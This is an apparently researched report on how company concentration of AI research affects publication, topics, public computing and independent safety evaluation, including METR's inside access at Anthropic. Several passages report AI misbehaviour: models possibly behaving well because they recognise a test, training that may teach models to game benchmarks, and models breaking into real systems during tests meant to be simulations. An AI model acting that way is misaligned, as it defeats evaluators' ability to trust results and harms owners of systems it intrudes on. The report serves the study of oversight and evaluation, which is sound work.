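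*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* provides a second hint. It uses the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten conferences to identify who funded the work. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The study suggests that large firms may be moving to their own publication channels, but a drop of two percentage points over two years is weak evidence for that. The sample also omits NeurIPS, the best-attended AI conference, because the database lacked it, and a company's own staff may not acknowledge their employer as a funder.

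Neither study looks at what companies allow their staff to publish, which would be much better evidence. Neither count goes past 2024, so both would miss any rules that companies tightened in 2025 or 2026. The best-documented retreat so far is in what companies disclose about their models rather than in how many papers they write.

Companies can restrict what university researchers publish, too. *Position* (2026), a paper on research contracts, describes a university team that set out in spring 2024 to build an AI negotiator for an online marketplace. Talks over what the team could publish delayed the project by months. The paper proposes a standard contract under which the researchers may release the model's design, training code and benchmarks, while the company keeps any model trained on its private data. This is a single case of friction over publication, and it doesn't show that such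 friction has got worse.

Hiring also reduces publication, because researchers who join companies publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to six large technology firms reduce the public literature by about 1,050 AI papers a year. This rough estimate assumes that the movers would otherwise have published like colleagues who took tenure-track jobs. The loss is equivalent to less than 2% of the 62,000 AI conference papers published in 2024. The firms recruit unusually productive researchers, so the loss in quality could be larger.

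### Influence over topics

Companies could steer the field without writing most of its papers. The usual evidence is Klinger and colleagues' finding that private-sector research concentrates on data-hungry deep learning. Houssard cites it alongside other work showing that company and mixed teams increasingly focus on a limited set of tasks and methods. It is hard to establish cause, though, because academics had good reasons to take up deep learning with or without encouragement from companies.

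Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, offer some support for this more innocent explanation. They compared the methods, tools and data sets named in language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022, and found that academic and company research grew more alike, particularly after major technical changes. This could be because both groups reacted to the same discoveries or because one followed the other. The most important of those discoveries, the transformer, came from Google.

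Houssard's results point more towards company influence. Purely academic teams still differed markedly from company teams in how they worked, but mixed teams chose questions and practices closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful. Mixed teams might resemble industry because company partners set the agenda, or because companies choose partners who already share their interests.

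If academics and companies are good at different things, more convergence would be a loss. Miserocchi and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues (2024) found academic researchers more likely to produce novel work, while industry's papers are cited more. According to Zhao and colleagues, the same study found that industry teams dominated state-of-the-art models and produced more disruptive work. This seems to conflict with Jurowetzki and colleagues' finding that researchers produce less disruptive papers the longer they stay in industry. But Liang and colleagues compare teams, while Jurowetzki and colleagues follow careers, so a company could keep its output disruptive by continually hiring new people.

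Funding is a more direct form of influence, but its effects look modest. In the study of company-funded papers, 10% of conference papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly funded ones. Company-funded papers also cited more recent work and favoured other company-funded papers, although by only about 2%. Despite its title, the study counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit as industry, so some of this money came from firms outside Big Tech.

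### Public computing

Governments have responded to the compute gap by offering researchers shared machines. In the United States, the main effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which has so far run as a pilot. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. This count does not measure how much computing each team received.

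In 2025 Congress had still not fully authorised or funded the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR Operations Center. The center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, is now working out how a permanent resource will operate.

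OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which equals the $35 million award roughly every six hours. The comparison is a little unfair because the award pays for running a service, not for buying chips. Even so, a programme of this size seems unlikely to let many university groups train anything close to a frontier model.

From 2014 to 2023, before the NAIRR pilot began, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Unless NAIRR allocates time differently, it may mostly help the universities that need it least.

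Other countries face a larger gap. France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have begun investing in domestic AI computing, but Pilz and colleagues describe most of these projects as small compared with the leading American machines. In March 2025, the operating AI supercomputers they found in the European Union, public and private, had a combined capacity of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Colossus's. The data set misses many machines, so the true European total is probably five to ten times higher.

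Taufer and colleagues accept that the US government cannot and should not try to match private industry. They want it to pay for research that companies have no reason to do, and they warn that chips bought in a one-off purchase would soon be obsolete. The largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a public machine that matched the world's largest when it opened would have less than a tenth of the largest machine's capacity two years later.

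## What does the concentration mean for independent safety and evaluation research?

More public computing would give outside researchers only part of what they need to check a company's safety claims, and they depend on the company for most of the rest.

### What an outside check requires

Suppose a company announces that its new model deceives users in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A researcher who wants to check this first needs access to the model, ideally to the exact version the company tested. If the model is on sale, the researcher can usually pay for access. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) prices a 36-hour research run at about $1,250 in model use, which many university groups could afford. But customers must accept the company's terms of service, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out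 that such terms can define which research the company permits.

A model might behave well in a test only because it recognised the test. To find out, a researcher would want the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters), or at least a record of its internal states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, but only the developer can grant this access to a closed one, however large the researcher's budget.

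The researcher would also need to know how the company trained the model. If the training included questions like those in the test, a low rate of deception on the test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game such benchmarks. Only the developer has the full training details, and few developers publish them. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The code alone wouldn't be enough, since much depends on the training data. The 80 probably include some open-weight models, which outsiders can still study in other ways.

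Repeating the experiment takes compute. Rerunning the test is cheap, but training a second model without the suspect questions, to see whether it deceives more, can be very expensive. Researchers can buy this compute, but at frontier scale it costs far more than a university research budget can cover.

Finally, researchers need the freedom to publish unwelcome results. Those who pay for ordinary access mostly have it, but those who see confidential material usually have to give the company some control over what they publish, so better access tends to bring less freedom.

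### Does the compute gap weaken scrutiny?

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that the concentration of compute leaves academics with a smaller part in evaluating and criticising the most influential systems. Universities can't afford to train large models, so academics move to research that needs less compute, or work on models that companies have chosen to release.

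The evidence for the first half of this argument is good. In a set of 650 notable models, academia's share of the top quarter by compute fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The share of papers by purely academic teams also tended to fall as compute became more important to a subfield. Across 25 subfields between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related terms in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in that share.

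But these figures measure who builds models and who writes papers, not how much scrutiny models get, so the claim that scrutiny will suffer is a prediction. One of Besiroglu and colleagues' own results is evidence against it. After Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, the number of papers at the NeurIPS conference studying BERT and its relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Many academic groups would have struggled to train such a model, but they could examine one once they had it. Hao and colleagues' finding that a typical foundation-model paper uses only four GPUs is consistent with this. Researchers who want to examine a finished model are probably limited mainly by access, rather than by the compute that limits experiments involving training a large one.

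Researchers mostly work with models they can download. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models. Among those that used or built on a model, the open-weight share was 95.8% in 2018–2022 and 91.8% in 2023–2025. These papers come from all of science and few are about safety, but they show how much a company influences research when it decides which models to release. Faults that appear only in closed models will get much less outside study.

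### Models that outsiders cannot query

Independent researchers cannot buy access to a model that its developer keeps internal, whatever their budget. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) write that OpenAI's researchers have models months ahead of the public frontier. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system, "Model 2", that the company considered slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5.

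Outsiders cannot repeat the company's tests on such a model or look for faults the company missed. They have to study older models, which may behave differently. They also have the least access to use inside the company, where the danger may be greatest. Anthropic argues in its report that, for some kinds of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended), catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

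Keeping a model internal may still be the safer decision. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable models can be safely released. Some of the debate is about keeping future models for internal use only. A company that did this for good safety reasons would also prevent independent testing of those models, unless it invited evaluators in.

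### Who publishes safety research, and on what

Most companies that do AI research publish nothing on AI's ethical, social or legal aspects, a field usually called "responsible AI". *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) examined about 680,000 papers from firms with at least one AI patent and 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities, published between 2010 and 2022. It identified the relevant papers with a trained classifier, keyword searches and Google's Gemini model. Of the firms that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI.

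That percentage counts firms, so a company with a single paper counts as much as Google. Some leading firms published about as much on responsible AI as elite universities did. Company papers less often discussed moral considerations, environmental concerns or ethical consequences, and company patents rarely cited the responsible-AI literature. The data end in 2022, and responsible AI overlaps only partly with what AI developers now call safety, which includes whether a model might evade human control.

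*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. This decline is unfortunate because the companies hold the records of how people use their products, and academics who want to study harm among real users have to work without those records.

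Paper counts miss some of the most important safety work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research shifting from universities to AI companies and to non-profits that have more resources and can move faster. These organisations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, including every METR review discussed below, so a database of journal and conference papers would probably understate their share of safety research.

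### Working inside or outside

Access is the main professional reason for a safety researcher to join a company. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, it helps staff test new models for dangerous abilities, build deliberately flawed models to try out safety methods on, and study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, also seems to be moving towards methods that need more compute.

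Employees may also hope to influence what the company does. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes campaigning inside Google against an AI deal with the Pentagon. He took his case to senior figures, including Jeff Dean, but Google signed the deal anyway. The dispute was about a military contract, so it is weak evidence on whether safety teams can delay an unsafe model.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes the broader objection that frontier companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable and brings dangerous systems closer, so a good engineer does harm by joining one. The argument is weaker for someone who would work only on safety, although safer models are also easier to sell.

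Chandar and Frazier, who stayed at Stanford and the University of Texas while friends and colleagues left for the companies, worry more about the effect on the public. If companies keep drawing away professors and students, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. This concern is compatible with the case for joining a company. One researcher may do better safety work there, but the public may still be worse off if nearly all researchers leave, because employees can't easily publish evidence against their employer.

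### Company money and research credits

Researchers who stay outside the companies can still depend on them financially. Companies often support academics with credits for the company's own cloud service or models. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, papers that acknowledged such credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on an open-weight model, after allowing for field, year and source of funding. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a large shared computer were 1.1 points more likely to rely on one. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because a GPU can run any model, while credits work only on one company's platform.

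The result on credits is fragile. It rests on only 940 papers with credits, and it shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance among the 61,689 papers with full data on authors' countries. It may also reflect self-selection, since researchers who already want to use a closed model have more reason to apply for credits. The result doesn't show that credits make researchers' conclusions more favorable to the company.

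Company funding is also hard to avoid. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* has six authors, four of whom list an affiliation with MIT's FutureTech project, which companies partly fund. The paper still criticizes industry's dominance. A more serious risk for safety research is that groups that need a company's goodwill to continue their work will avoid certain questions, which a study of published papers could not easily detect.

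### Evaluators with inside access

A few organisations outside the universities now see far more than an ordinary customer does. METR is the best-documented case. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside those companies.

METR's level of access varied in its later work at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and expected later projects to have different terms.

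For a second project, METR placed a team inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees and interviewed company staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. In a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026) adds that six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

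Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they can't check most of the evidence for it.

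Even so, the public learned something it could not have found out otherwise. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

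Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests meant to be simulations. The company's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three. While preparing material to share with METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which led them to the fourth case.

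The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested Claude Mythos 5 and reported an incident from that work. Anthropic says it is standard for models to run without their usual safeguards in cybersecurity evaluations. Ordinary customers don't get this access, which matters because a tester who gets only refusals learns about the safeguards but little about what the model could do if they failed.

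All of this access depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the company's own commitments and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has recently brought in what *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. METR at least does not depend on Anthropic financially. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, roughly twice the federal award for the centre that will run NAIRR.

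University researchers do not seem to get anything comparable. Besides METR, Anthropic names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and Hugging Face as a possible one, none of which is a university. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) want universities to stop competing at the frontier and become trusted evaluators instead, a role close to the auditing one suggested in the 2023 *Science* article. But they also say universities are increasingly unable to examine or reproduce proprietary models. Without better access, academics could take on this role only for models that companies sell or give away.

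### Remedies for access

The easiest remedy is a "safe harbour", a developer's promise or a law that protects researchers who test a model in good faith from being sued or losing their accounts. It would let them test and publish freely, but it would not give them access to weights, training details or unreleased models.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend third-party audits and "structured access", in which outsiders study a system under controlled conditions. They also want public computing programmes to prioritise research on safety, security and interpretability, which would help researchers repeat experiments. If Trišović and Sivaloganathan are right about credits, those programmes should offer time on hardware that can run any model.

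Even if a few auditors get deeper access, everyone else still has to rely on their judgement. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. A loss of control over AI would also harm scientists outside the companies, but they have less to gain from faster development, so they might weigh speed against safety differently. However, published details can help rivals or malicious users. Anthropic gives both reasons for withholding information, and keeping details from rivals also protects its business.

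The law is moving towards requiring outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them. It also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. This could give evaluators internal access without the developer's consent. A voluntary code of practice under the Act also calls for developers to use outside evaluators, with exceptions. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

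An academic could gain access under the European rules as one of the Commission's experts, working on the Commission's questions. Neither law gives researchers a right to examine a closed model for their own projects. The EU has created a similar right in its Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study the risks those platforms pose.
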